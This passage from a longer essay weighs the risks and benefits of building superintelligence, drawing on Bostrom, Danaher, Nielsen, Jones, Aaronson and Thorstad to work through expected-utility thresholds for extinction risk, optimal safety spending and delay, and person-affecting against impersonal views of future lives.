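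In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom emphasizes the dangers of a world without superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes, and humanity would still face other existential risks, which he expects to grow. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person gains nothing by playing. His analogy fits best for people alive now. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Haggstrom objects that it leaves out future generations and that nobody has asked the patients for their consent.

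A small example shows how much the baseline can matter. Count only the years of life ahead of people alive today, and take a forecaster who gives advanced AI a 90% chance of raising the average to 60 years and a 10% chance of killing everyone at once. With AI, the expected number of years is

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 54.

Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy at about 40 years. Suppose someone expects it to be 54 years with advanced AI. If medicine would otherwise stand still, advanced AI adds 14 years, and she should be an optimist. If ordinary research, helped by weaker AI, would raise the average to 57 years anyway, advanced AI lowers it by three years, and she should be a pessimist. But if the world without advanced AI also has a 15% chance that war or an engineered plague soon kills everyone, its average falls to 0.85 × 57, or about 48 years, and the same forecast makes her an optimist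 again.

Danaher sees this kind of dependence as a reason to avoid comparisons, since a person's optimism would shift with the world she happened to choose. But the choice doesn't have to be arbitrary. If she is deciding whether to support a five-year delay, the relevant baseline is what would probably happen during and after the delay, not a world in which nobody ever builds advanced AI. Danaher's question of whether the good will prevail is still worth asking, but the answer wouldn't tell this person whether to support the delay.

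### Five objections to techno-optimism

Danaher discusses five critiques of techno-optimism and concludes that its strong versions can't be defended. One of them, the values critique, is that people disagree about what makes life good. He suggests answering it by showing that things are improving by so many standards that every critic will care about some of them. This reply works better for vaccines than for a technology that might lengthen lives while reducing freedom.

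The treadmill critique is that people get used to improvements and soon want more. Danaher answers that this applies mainly to how satisfied people feel. Someone who lives to 150 is better off than someone who dies at 70, even if she has grown used to the prospect of a long life.

According to the unsustainability critique, growth will exhaust the Earth's resources, and the universe itself will eventually run down. Optimists point out that products can be made with less material. An aluminium drinks can, for example, weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. Critics reply that total resource use often rises even as each product needs less. Danaher's only response to the universe running down is to speculate that future technology might make it possible to avoid that fate.

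The insufficiency critique, which matters more for AI, is that inventions alone don't make the good prevail. Danaher largely agrees. A society also needs institutions that pick out the ideas worth pursuing, but markets select for profit and democracies for popularity. So an optimist about AI has to be fairly optimistic about companies and governments too.

Danaher thinks the most serious critique of optimism is that it is irrational, since nobody can predict technology reliably more than a few years ahead and confidence about the distant future therefore looks like faith. He replies that if life is good now, an optimist need only expect society to stay close to its present course. This reply helps little with advanced AI, which would be a large departure from that course. He also replies that ignorance of the future undermines pessimism just as much. That is true, but it is a reason to be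 neither an optimist nor a pessimist. His main answer is a more modest kind of optimism.

### Optimism as a way of acting

Danaher's agency-based optimism consists of four claims. It is rational to believe that technology could, and perhaps will, play a key role in making the good prevail. Whether this happens depends to a meaningful extent on what people do together, including the goals they choose and the institutions they build. If people believe they can succeed, they are more likely to act, and so more likely to succeed. People should therefore cultivate this belief and act on it.

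He adapts this from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, who draws on psychological studies of individuals. People with idealised views of their romantic partners tended to have better relationships, and patients with HIV or breast cancer who believed they could influence their health tended to do better. Such patients may feel less stress and take better care of themselves. Bortolotti warns that believing everything will be fine doesn't help if people then do nothing.

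The argument is weakest where it moves from patients to humanity. A patient who decides to take her medicine usually takes it, but a citizen who believes that humanity can manage AI still has to persuade companies and governments, and she may conclude that other people will do that. Fear, like optimism, can also motivate people to act together.

Agency-based optimism is partly a belief about the future and partly a policy for action. Imagine two engineers who both think that a good outcome has a 30% chance if few people work on AI safety, and an 80% chance if many do. They also agree that there is a 40% chance that many will. Their overall credence in a good outcome is

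0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5.

Suppose two people make exactly the same forecast about AI, but only one of them joins a safety project. Only that person is an agency-based optimist in Danaher's full sense, because the two differ in how they choose to act. Someone can believe that good outcomes are possible if people work for them and still think that people probably won't. That person could even be a pessimist by Königs's definition.

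The benefits of confidence also don't justify unlimited confidence. Suppose an engineer's confidence would make her work harder and raise the chance of success from 50% to 52%. If she then believed the chance was 52%, she would be right. Believing it was 90% might make her work even harder, but it would be false comfort. She would do better to keep an accurate estimate and commit herself to the work, which Danaher's theory allows.

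### Wise and foolish optimists

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen reaches a similar position from a much more pessimistic starting point. Nielsen, a scientist who wrote a book on neural networks, came to doubt whether he should work on technology at all. He thinks science will probably uncover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods by which a small group could cause a catastrophe, and that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would speed up their discovery.

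He nevertheless argues that people can take existential risk seriously and be optimists. He compares those who deny the risk to a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism" and carries on as if nothing were wrong. Wise optimists, by contrast, study the danger closely and then work to overcome it.

Nielsen is more specific than Danaher about what that work is. Markets supply safety well when a product visibly harms its buyers. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after several crashes, and rival manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow or falls on everyone. Early refrigerators leaked ammonia, which killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. Decades passed before scientists discovered that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, and governments then agreed to replace them under the Montreal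 Protocol. Nielsen wants much more of this "non-market" safety for AI, and uses the word "coceleration" for advancing safety and capabilities together, with enough safety at each stage.

The Montreal Protocol also complicates Danaher's claim that believing in success leads people to act. Nielsen observes that the worse humanity expects a threat to be, the better it responds. The governments that signed the treaty presumably needed both to fear losing the ozone layer and to have some confidence that they could save it.

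He is less convincing when he calls prediction the passive view of an outsider. People do decide together how fast AI develops, as he says, but anyone choosing between two safety projects has to predict which will help more. He also finds "hubris in pessimism", because people easily mistake not knowing a solution for there being none. This warning is fair, and the dangers he heard about at school, such as acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer, support it. But they are weaker evidence about AI, because people had decades to correct those mistakes and might not have as long with superintelligence.

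Nielsen closes with a story from the physicist Richard Feynman, who worked on the atomic bomb. After the war, Feynman saw people building a bridge and thought they were crazy, because he expected everything to be destroyed soon. Almost forty years later, he was glad they had gone ahead. Even if he had been right to fear another war, the bridge was worth building, since the war might not happen and people could use the bridge in the meantime. But building the bridge didn't make war more likely, whereas building more capable AI may bring a catastrophe closer.

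Nielsen writes that he would favour a future shared with superintelligent machines if he were confident that the organisations building them put non-market safety first. In 2024 he lacked that confidence, so he advised people against joining any that weren't making major sacrifices for safety, and he planned to work on safety outside them.

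## Weighing outcomes by how likely and how good they are

Königs left open how small the risk of extinction must be before people should welcome superintelligence. Several economists have tried to calculate this threshold using the expected-utility rule, which the traveller used to choose between an early and a late start. The rule is to take the option with the highest expected value, measured in utility.

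### Why follow the rule

The simplest defence of the rule is that it works best in the long run. A traveller who flies every week and always picks the option with the highest expected value will almost certainly do better over the years than one who doesn't, because good and bad luck average out. This defence doesn't extend to human extinction, because humanity would have no later chances to make up for the loss.

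Another defence doesn't depend on repetition. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility:

- She can compare any two gambles.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and some other prize to a coin toss between B and that same prize.
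- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

Defenders think it is irrational to break these conditions. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C. She would end up with C again and less money.

The last condition is the hardest to accept when C is everyone's death, because it rules out the view that no benefit could justify any chance of extinction. People don't apply such a rule to their own deaths, since they drive across town for dinner despite the small risk of a fatal crash. Someone can still hold that extinction is different. Other critics reject the condition about coin tosses because they want to give the worst outcome extra weight.

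The proof also gives utility numbers a meaning. Suppose death has a utility of 0 and a healthy life has a utility of 1. If a woman with chronic pain would accept an operation with up to a 10% risk of death to cure the pain, but no more, her present life has a utility of 0.9.

### The largest risk worth taking

The acceptable-risk threshold is the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead still beats the alternative. Suppose that advanced AI has utility S if it succeeds and D if it ends in disaster, that the baseline has utility B, and that the probability of disaster is p. Going ahead is better when

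(1 − p) × S + p × D > B,

which is the same as

p < (S − B) / (S − D).

The threshold is therefore the gain from success divided by the difference in value between success and disaster. For Königs's technology, with extinction at −100 and the status quo at 0, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%, if success is worth 10. If success is worth 50, it rises to 50/150, or about 33%. His 20% risk is above the first threshold but below the second.

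If disaster has a value of 0, the formula simplifies to 1 − B/S. A future 25% better than the baseline then justifies a risk of disaster of up to 20%, and a future twice as good justifies up to 50%. It is hard to know how much better the future would be, but one approach is to infer it from the choices people already make between money and safety.

### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones does this in a simple model. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g and carries a probability δ of extinction for each year that people run it. They choose how many years, T, to run it. By then consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity's chance of having survived is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics easy, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors consume the same amount every year afterwards.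 If u(c) is the utility of a year of life at consumption c, and death has utility 0, the best T is the one that maximises

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The size of the population and the weight given to future years multiply everything equally, so they don't affect the answer.

Now consider running the AI slightly longer. Consumption rises in proportion to g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to utility, where u′(c) is marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. But there is also a probability δ of losing u(c) altogether. Continuing is worthwhile while the expected loss is no larger than the gain. Dividing both by u′(c)c gives Jones's rule:

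δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)c).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A typical American figure for the value of a life is $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is about 6.

Jones sets g at a deliberately generous 10%, five times the average US growth rate of the past 150 years. If δ is 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and the gain is 10%, so people should start. They should stop when v(c) reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of life rises as people get richer.

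Suppose first that utility rises with the logarithm of consumption. If today's consumption is 1, v(c) is 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, after consumption has grown about 55-fold. US income per head has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At 10% growth, a 55-fold increase takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.

Economists use a coefficient of risk aversion to measure how fast marginal utility falls. The coefficient is 1 for log utility. With a coefficient of 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 1.57 times today's. People should then stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. With a coefficient of 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, when consumption is 27% higher and the total risk is 2%.

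If δ is 2% instead of 1%, nobody should start, whatever the coefficient, because the first year would bring an expected loss of 2% × 6, or 12% of consumption, for a gain of 10%. Starting is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Even with log utility, the best run is under seven years when δ is 1.5%. Someone who doesn't know whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2% therefore can't tell whether to run this AI for decades or not at all.

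### Why extra wealth adds less and less

An extra $1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same utility, about 0.7 on a scale where a year of American life today is worth 6, so utility has no upper limit. With a risk aversion of 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second 0.25, the third 0.125, and the total never exceeds 1. Infinite wealth would therefore make a year of life only a sixth better than today. By the threshold formula, replacing today's living standards with infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or 14%.

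In slides for a 2025 talk called *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones observed that we need more years to enjoy the things we have, rather than a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further growth, so they become more cautious.

The choice between log utility and a ceiling on utility matters enough to need defending. Jones notes that with log utility, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which he finds unappealing. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also prefer a risk-aversion coefficient above 1, because most estimates for individuals are that high. But those estimates come from choices between amounts of money that people might have, so they are weak evidence about life at 55 times today's consumption.

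The ceiling may also rise. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024) reports Philip Trammell's objection that infinite wealth buys a better life now than it would have a thousand years ago, because people have since invented new medicines and other goods. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 7.7, the threshold for infinite wealth would go from 14% to 22%, which is a large change but nowhere near what log utility implies.

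### What longer lives would justify

In Jones's other model, there is a single risk of extinction at the start, and growth happens over time. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk that is acceptable in this model for an AI that raises growth to 10% or makes everyone infinitely rich, with and without halving the death rate.

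| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For someone with a risk aversion of 2, going from 10% growth to infinite wealth raises the threshold by about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24 points. Extra years of life don't have diminishing returns the way extra money does. Jones says longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", because cancer and AI would both end a person's life.

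A rough calculation shows where the figures come from. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and 1% of people die each year, so each year counts for about 2% less than the one before. The whole future is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 full years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. The threshold for this gain alone is 1 − 50/67, or 25%.

That 25% depends on how much ordinary medicine would lower the death rate anyway. If it would halve the rate, Jones's formula gives a threshold of only about 4%, assuming 10% growth and a risk aversion of 2. Halving the death rate also doubles life expectancy to 200 years, which is longer than even Amodei forecasts. So the medical argument for taking a large risk works only if the cures would extend life enormously and we couldn't get them without dangerous AI.

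### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 0.02. If extinction has utility 0, that would mean he thinks the answers would make the future about 2% better.

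Some readers mistook the figure for his estimate of the danger. In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that it was only a risk he would accept. He gave a separate probability, also about 2%, that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with "extreme caution". If those two chances cancel out, humanity gets the answers without lowering its overall chance of survival.

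A 2% risk is much easier to accept once than many times. If people build 35 AI systems, each with a separate 2% risk of causing human extinction, the chance of surviving them all is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, so the total risk is about 51%. A government that would never accept a 51% risk all at once could still take it on by approving the systems one at a time.

This can be rational. If each system made the future 2.1% better, all 35 together would make it about twice as good, and the whole series would pass the expected-utility test. But diminishing returns make such steady gains unlikely. For someone with a risk aversion of 2 who cares only about wealth, even infinite wealth would justify no more than seven 2% risks.

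Scott Alexander replied to Aaronson in Astral Codex Ten's *Kelly Bets On Civilization*. He imagines a gambler with $1,000 who guesses coin tosses correctly 75% of the time and can bet on them at double or nothing. Each dollar she bets becomes $1.50 on average. If she bets everything five times in a row, she will have about $7,600 on average, but she has a 76% chance of ending up with nothing. Under the Kelly formula, a rule for sizing bets, she should bet half her money each time.

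Alexander concludes that nobody should bet everything, even at excellent odds. If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly, they would probably end up rich after a few accidents. If they tried ten technologies like AI at the same odds, they would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten.

The gambler's mistake is to maximise expected money. Maximising expected utility can avoid it. A gambler with log utility would bet exactly half and never risk everything, because having nothing would be infinitely bad for her. Alexander accepts the tiny risk that the first vaccination carried, and he would find a world that never tried AI depressing. He therefore doesn't seem to think extinction is infinitely bad, so he too needs a threshold.

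His warning is more serious for people who think utility has no ceiling. As Houlden notes, a gamble between extinction and slightly more than doubling total welfare raises expected value every time people take it. But if they kept taking it, they would almost certainly go extinct.

### What reducing the risk is worth

Jones's first paper is about whether to use a dangerous AI. The paper behind his 2025 talk assumes that AI is coming and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, Jones (2025) argues, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

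1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000

per person. That is more than a year's US output per head, which is about $85,000. Spread over the ten or twenty years in which the danger might arrive, it comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year. Americans have made a comparable sacrifice before. During the Covid-19 pandemic they gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a death rate of around 0.3%.

How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction within ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3% of GDP every year, and if the risk starts at 0.1%, it is to spend nothing.

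Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

For the United States, 8.1% of GDP is about $2.3 trillion a year. The least certain input is how much safety that money would buy, because nobody has tried spending that much and there may not be enough people who can do useful safety research. The case for spending 1% is much stronger than the case for spending 8% or 16%.

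Time, like money, can reduce risk. Houlden adds a six-month pause to Jones's first model and assumes that safety research during the pause cuts the yearly risk by 5 or 10%. If AI brings 30% growth, the pause helps only if the benefit of extra wealth diminishes slowly and either people discount the future little or the pause achieves the larger cut. In the other cases, people would run the AI only briefly, so the delay would do more harm than the small cut in yearly risk would do good.

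### Is extinction the sum of individual deaths?

In both papers Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as just as bad as the certain death of 10% of people, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the thresholds.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, checked the assumption against what governments spend on another threat to everyone. She estimates that the United States paid about $3 billion to make it less likely that an asteroid would wipe out its population over ten years. The probability fell by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people to protect, this implies

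$3,000,000,000 / (0.000012 × 340,000,000) ≈ $750,000

per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that she takes as Jones's benchmark. Europe spends about half as much per head, and most other countries spend almost nothing.

Chevalier suggests that people may really care less about extinction than the number of deaths would imply, or that they may find small probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also leave others to pay, which is more tempting with AI because a country that ignores the risk may profit while its rivals slow down. Her figures can't separate these explanations, so although they are good evidence that governments won't spend what Jones recommends, they are only weak evidence that spending that much would be a mistake.

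The result also depends on whose welfare is counted. Jones's main spending case leaves out future generations, and adding one as large as the present population raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. *The A.I. Dilemma* includes future people but discounts their welfare, which can produce odd results. Growiec and Prettner find that, with a discount rate of 3% a year and log utility, 30% growth followed by certain extinction after about 42 years is as good as ordinary growth forever.

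### One planner choosing for everyone

Jones's model has one average person, but the value of a year of life depends on income, so people who agree about every fact can still want opposite policies. Suppose two people both have a risk aversion of 2 and expect the same 10% growth. If one consumes half the US average, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of her own consumption, and she should want to start even at a yearly risk of 2%. If the other consumes twice the average, a year of life is worth 13 years of his own consumption, and he should refuse even at 1%.

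By the same formula, billionaires should be the most cautious people, but the founders of AI companies are not. They may think the risk is lower than other people do, or they may be unusually willing to gamble, as Jones's slides suggest entrepreneurs are. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few such people, or political leaders who feel forced to keep up with rivals, will in practice decide for everyone. In Jones's first model, at a yearly risk of 1%, a leader with log utility would run the AI for 40 years, while a public with a risk aversion of 2 would want to stop after four and a half.

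### Invented numbers

Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". His second model avoids this problem by producing thresholds that readers can compare with their own credences. But these thresholds also depend on uncertain inputs.

Growiec and Prettner use a similar model with 30% growth under AI and a discount rate of 3%. Their threshold for the probability of immediate extinction is 45% with log utility, 0.28% with a risk aversion of 1.5, and about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) Jones's threshold for a risk aversion of 2 is 4.9%, thousands of times higher than theirs, although he assumes slower growth.

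Most of the difference comes from how good they assume life already is. Jones infers this from the $10 million value of a life. Growiec and Prettner give life zero utility at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. At US levels of consumption, subsistence would then cost less than a dollar a year. If people instead consumed 50 times subsistence, the threshold for a risk aversion of 1.5 would be about 9% rather than 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner's smallest thresholds therefore deserve little weight, but their finding that greater risk aversion sharply lowers the threshold holds under either assumption.

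The growth rates are just as uncertain. Jones's first model has no growth once people switch the AI off. When Houlden allowed 2% growth without AI, the best length of time to run the AI, given nearly logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly risk, fell from 37 years to 15. This cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%.

Jones himself now doubts that 10% growth will come soon. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that "weak links", the tasks machines can't yet do, hold back the rest of the economy. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but people have not become 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes the forecast in its title from Jones's essay. In a model Jones built with Chris Tonetti, explosive growth may take 75 years to arrive,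 according to a summary from Princeton.

Slower growth makes the rule much stricter. If AI raises growth to only 5%, the highest acceptable yearly risk is 5%/6, or about 0.8%, so people should refuse even the 1% risk that was acceptable for 40 years at the faster rate. Jones adds that weak links may bring the dangers sooner while delaying the benefits, since a criminal with a superhuman AI programmer needs to break into only one virology laboratory.

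## Whose lives count: people alive now or everyone who might live

When Jones added the welfare of one future generation to his spending model and kept its assumptions about AI the same, the best level of spending on AI safety nearly doubled.

On the impersonal view, good lives that might come to exist count in favour of an outcome, so extinction is bad partly because it prevents them. On the person-affecting view, an outcome matters only for its effects on people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. The philosopher Bostrom has argued from each view, in papers published 23 years apart. Someone who accepts all his facts could be willing to wait a century for advanced AI after reading the impersonal argument, but want it within ten years after reading the person-affecting one.

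### Lives that might fill the galaxies

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars. Suppose that a giant computer powered by each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support

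10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Someone who doubts that a computer could have a mind can count only biological people, at ten billion to a star. The loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed, even though these figures seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could hasten or delay settlement by a few decades at most. If settlers could use the stars for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total, which is as bad as adding one percentage point to the chance of losing everything.

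The argument assumes that the future lives would be worth living, that each counts in full no matter how many others there are, and that it doesn't matter when they take place. It doesn't support never building advanced AI, because nearly all of these lives would also be lost if humanity never developed the technology to settle other stars.

### How long the future may last

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such calculations greatly exaggerate the value of reducing the risk. He starts with a later figure of Bostrom's, which assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives in all. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. That cut is much larger than it sounds, because for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance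 of lasting a billion years, the risk has to stay below about two in a million in every century. People who worry about existential risk often put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, so it would have to fall about 100,000-fold and stay that low for ten million centuries.

Averting one danger also leaves all the others. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to last about four more centuries. At ten billion lives a century, that makes 40 billion future people. If the risk is 1% in every century, the figure is about a trillion. The philosopher William MacAskill had estimated 50 million billion. Falling birth rates could reduce the number further. Thorstad cites a projection in which women have 1.66 children on average and no more than about 30 billion people are born after today.

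He works out what a short future does to the value of safety in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that every century of human life is equally valuable and carries a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity's expected future, if it gets through the present century, is worth 1/0.2 = 5 centuries, counting this one. Removing this century's risk entirely raises the chance of getting through it from 80% to 100%, so the gain is

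0.2 × 5 = 1 century.

With a 2% risk in every century, the gain is 0.02 × 50, which is again one century. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel. This is surprising because people who think the risk is high usually value safety more for that reason.

The calculation changes if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent powerful technologies, and that the survivors may be fairly safe afterwards. If the risk of extinction is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one, humanity can expect an average of 10,000 more centuries if it survives this one, so removing this century's risk adds 2,000 centuries on average. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall that far.

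Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that reducing risk can still be hugely valuable even if humanity probably won't become safer. Someone might be 90% sure that the risk will stay at 20% a century forever, and give the safer future only a 10% chance. Her expected gain from removing this century's risk would still be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2,000, or about 201 centuries. For the gain to be ordinary in size, she would have to be almost certain that humanity will never become safe, and it is hard to see what could make anyone so sure.

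This is a good reply, but it changes the case for safety. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that very advanced AI could make humanity safe, and a reader of the post objected that this case won't appeal to people who don't believe in superintelligence. Another reader thought that settling many star systems would be enough, since no single disaster would reach them all. Anyone who relies on AI to end the time of perils has a strong reason to build it carefully but also a reason to build it eventually.

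The size of the future matters when deciding whether to spend money on AI safety or on, say, malaria nets. It matters much less when choosing between safety and speed, because an AI catastrophe and a plague that strikes while people wait for safer AI would both destroy the same future. The risk from everything other than AI limits how long it is worth waiting. If that risk is 1% a century, waiting a century lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point, so it is worth waiting about a century to cut the risk from AI by one point. If it is 20% a century, the same cut is worth a delay of only about five years. Both delays are far shorter than ten million years, a figure that leaves out the chance of humanity dying out during the wait.

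### Should possible people count?

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that possible future lives count, but supporters of the person-affecting view deny this. If a couple decides not to have a child who would have been happy, no one is worse off, so it is hard to say whom they have wronged. The impersonal view can also be extremely demanding. With 10²⁹ lives at stake every second, almost any sacrifice by people alive now could be worthwhile if it slightly improved humanity's chances.

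*against person affecting views* (2009) tests the view that only effects on particular people matter by imagining that something sterilises everyone alive. People are unhappy about it, but their lives go on, and humanity ends when the last of them dies. On this view, the end of humanity adds nothing bad beyond the disappointment of those who wanted children. Many people will feel that this leaves out most of what is wrong.

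In practice, a strict person-affecting view of AI counts little besides the interests of people alive today. A large change in policy alters who meets whom and when they conceive their children, so hardly anyone alive a century later would have existed without that change. This means that hardly any of them can be better or worse off because of it.

The usual defence of the person-affecting view has another awkward result. It claims that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and that existing can't be better or worse for a person than never existing. These claims imply that creating happy people isn't good, but as *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* points out, they also imply that creating miserable people isn't bad. An AI-run tyranny over generations yet to be conceived would then be no worse than an empty planet. Many supporters of the view respond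 that bad lives count against an outcome although good lives don't count in favour of it. Most people think the same about having children, but the response needs a separate justification.

### Surgery and Russian roulette

*Astronomical Waste* already contained the beginnings of the opposite argument. Bostrom wrote that if only existing people matter, humanity must reach the stars while today's people are still alive to benefit. They have to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive.

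In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares developing advanced AI to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because declining isn't safe either. The patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up, and without the operation she can expect to live only a few more months. He thinks everyone alive is in her position, because aging will kill anyone who doesn't die of something else first. The comparison exaggerates the urgency for most people, though, because a typical person has decades left and can wait much longer than the patient for a better surgeon.

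His first model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

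(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If people live to 150, as Amodei forecasts, a 30-year-old would have 120 years left, and the threshold would be 1 − 40/120, or 67%.

The general formula also allows for a better life. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the risk with it, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life in each case. Launching now is better than never launching when

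x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If life after a successful launch is twice as good, a gain of only 20 years justifies a risk of up to 67% instead of 33%.

### How long to wait for safer AI

Nobody has to choose between now and never. Bostrom's next model lets safety research cut the risk by a fixed fraction every year while people go on dying of other causes. If the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a rate r, a launch after t years gives the average person

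(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

years of life. The first part is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of still being alive then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that would follow.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, launching at once gives an expected 700 years of life. The best wait is 8.8 years, which raises the expected figure to 774 years and lowers the risk to 32%. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but too many people would die before it happened.

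The best delay is longest when safety research reduces the risk at a moderate rate and the initial risk is very high. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, people should launch immediately even if the risk is 50%, because waiting achieves so little. If it cuts the risk by 90% a year, they should wait about 20 months, because most of the safety work is done by then. Under most assumptions, the best delay is under ten years.

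The table applies different values to the same forecast, a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year. The first four rows follow from Bostrom's formulas. The last two come from a simple impersonal calculation that maximises the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch. It treats everything before the launch as negligible compared with the future that would follow.

| What counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
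|---|---|---|
| People alive now, every year of life equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
| The same, with later years discounted by 3% a year | 15.3 years | 23% |
| The same, with life twice as good after the launch | 5.7 years | 37% |
| The same, with diminishing returns to extra years | about 9 years | 31% |
| All future lives, other extinction risks 20% a century | 48 years | 4% |
| All future lives, other extinction risks 1% a century | 108 years | 0.2% |

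In the last case, about 93% of the people alive today would die before the launch. Someone who counts only living people would think that a terrible price, while someone who counts all future lives would think it well worth paying. They don't disagree about any fact. (The impersonal figures also assume that safety research keeps cutting the risk by 5% a year for a century, which may be too hopeful.)

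### Discounting the future

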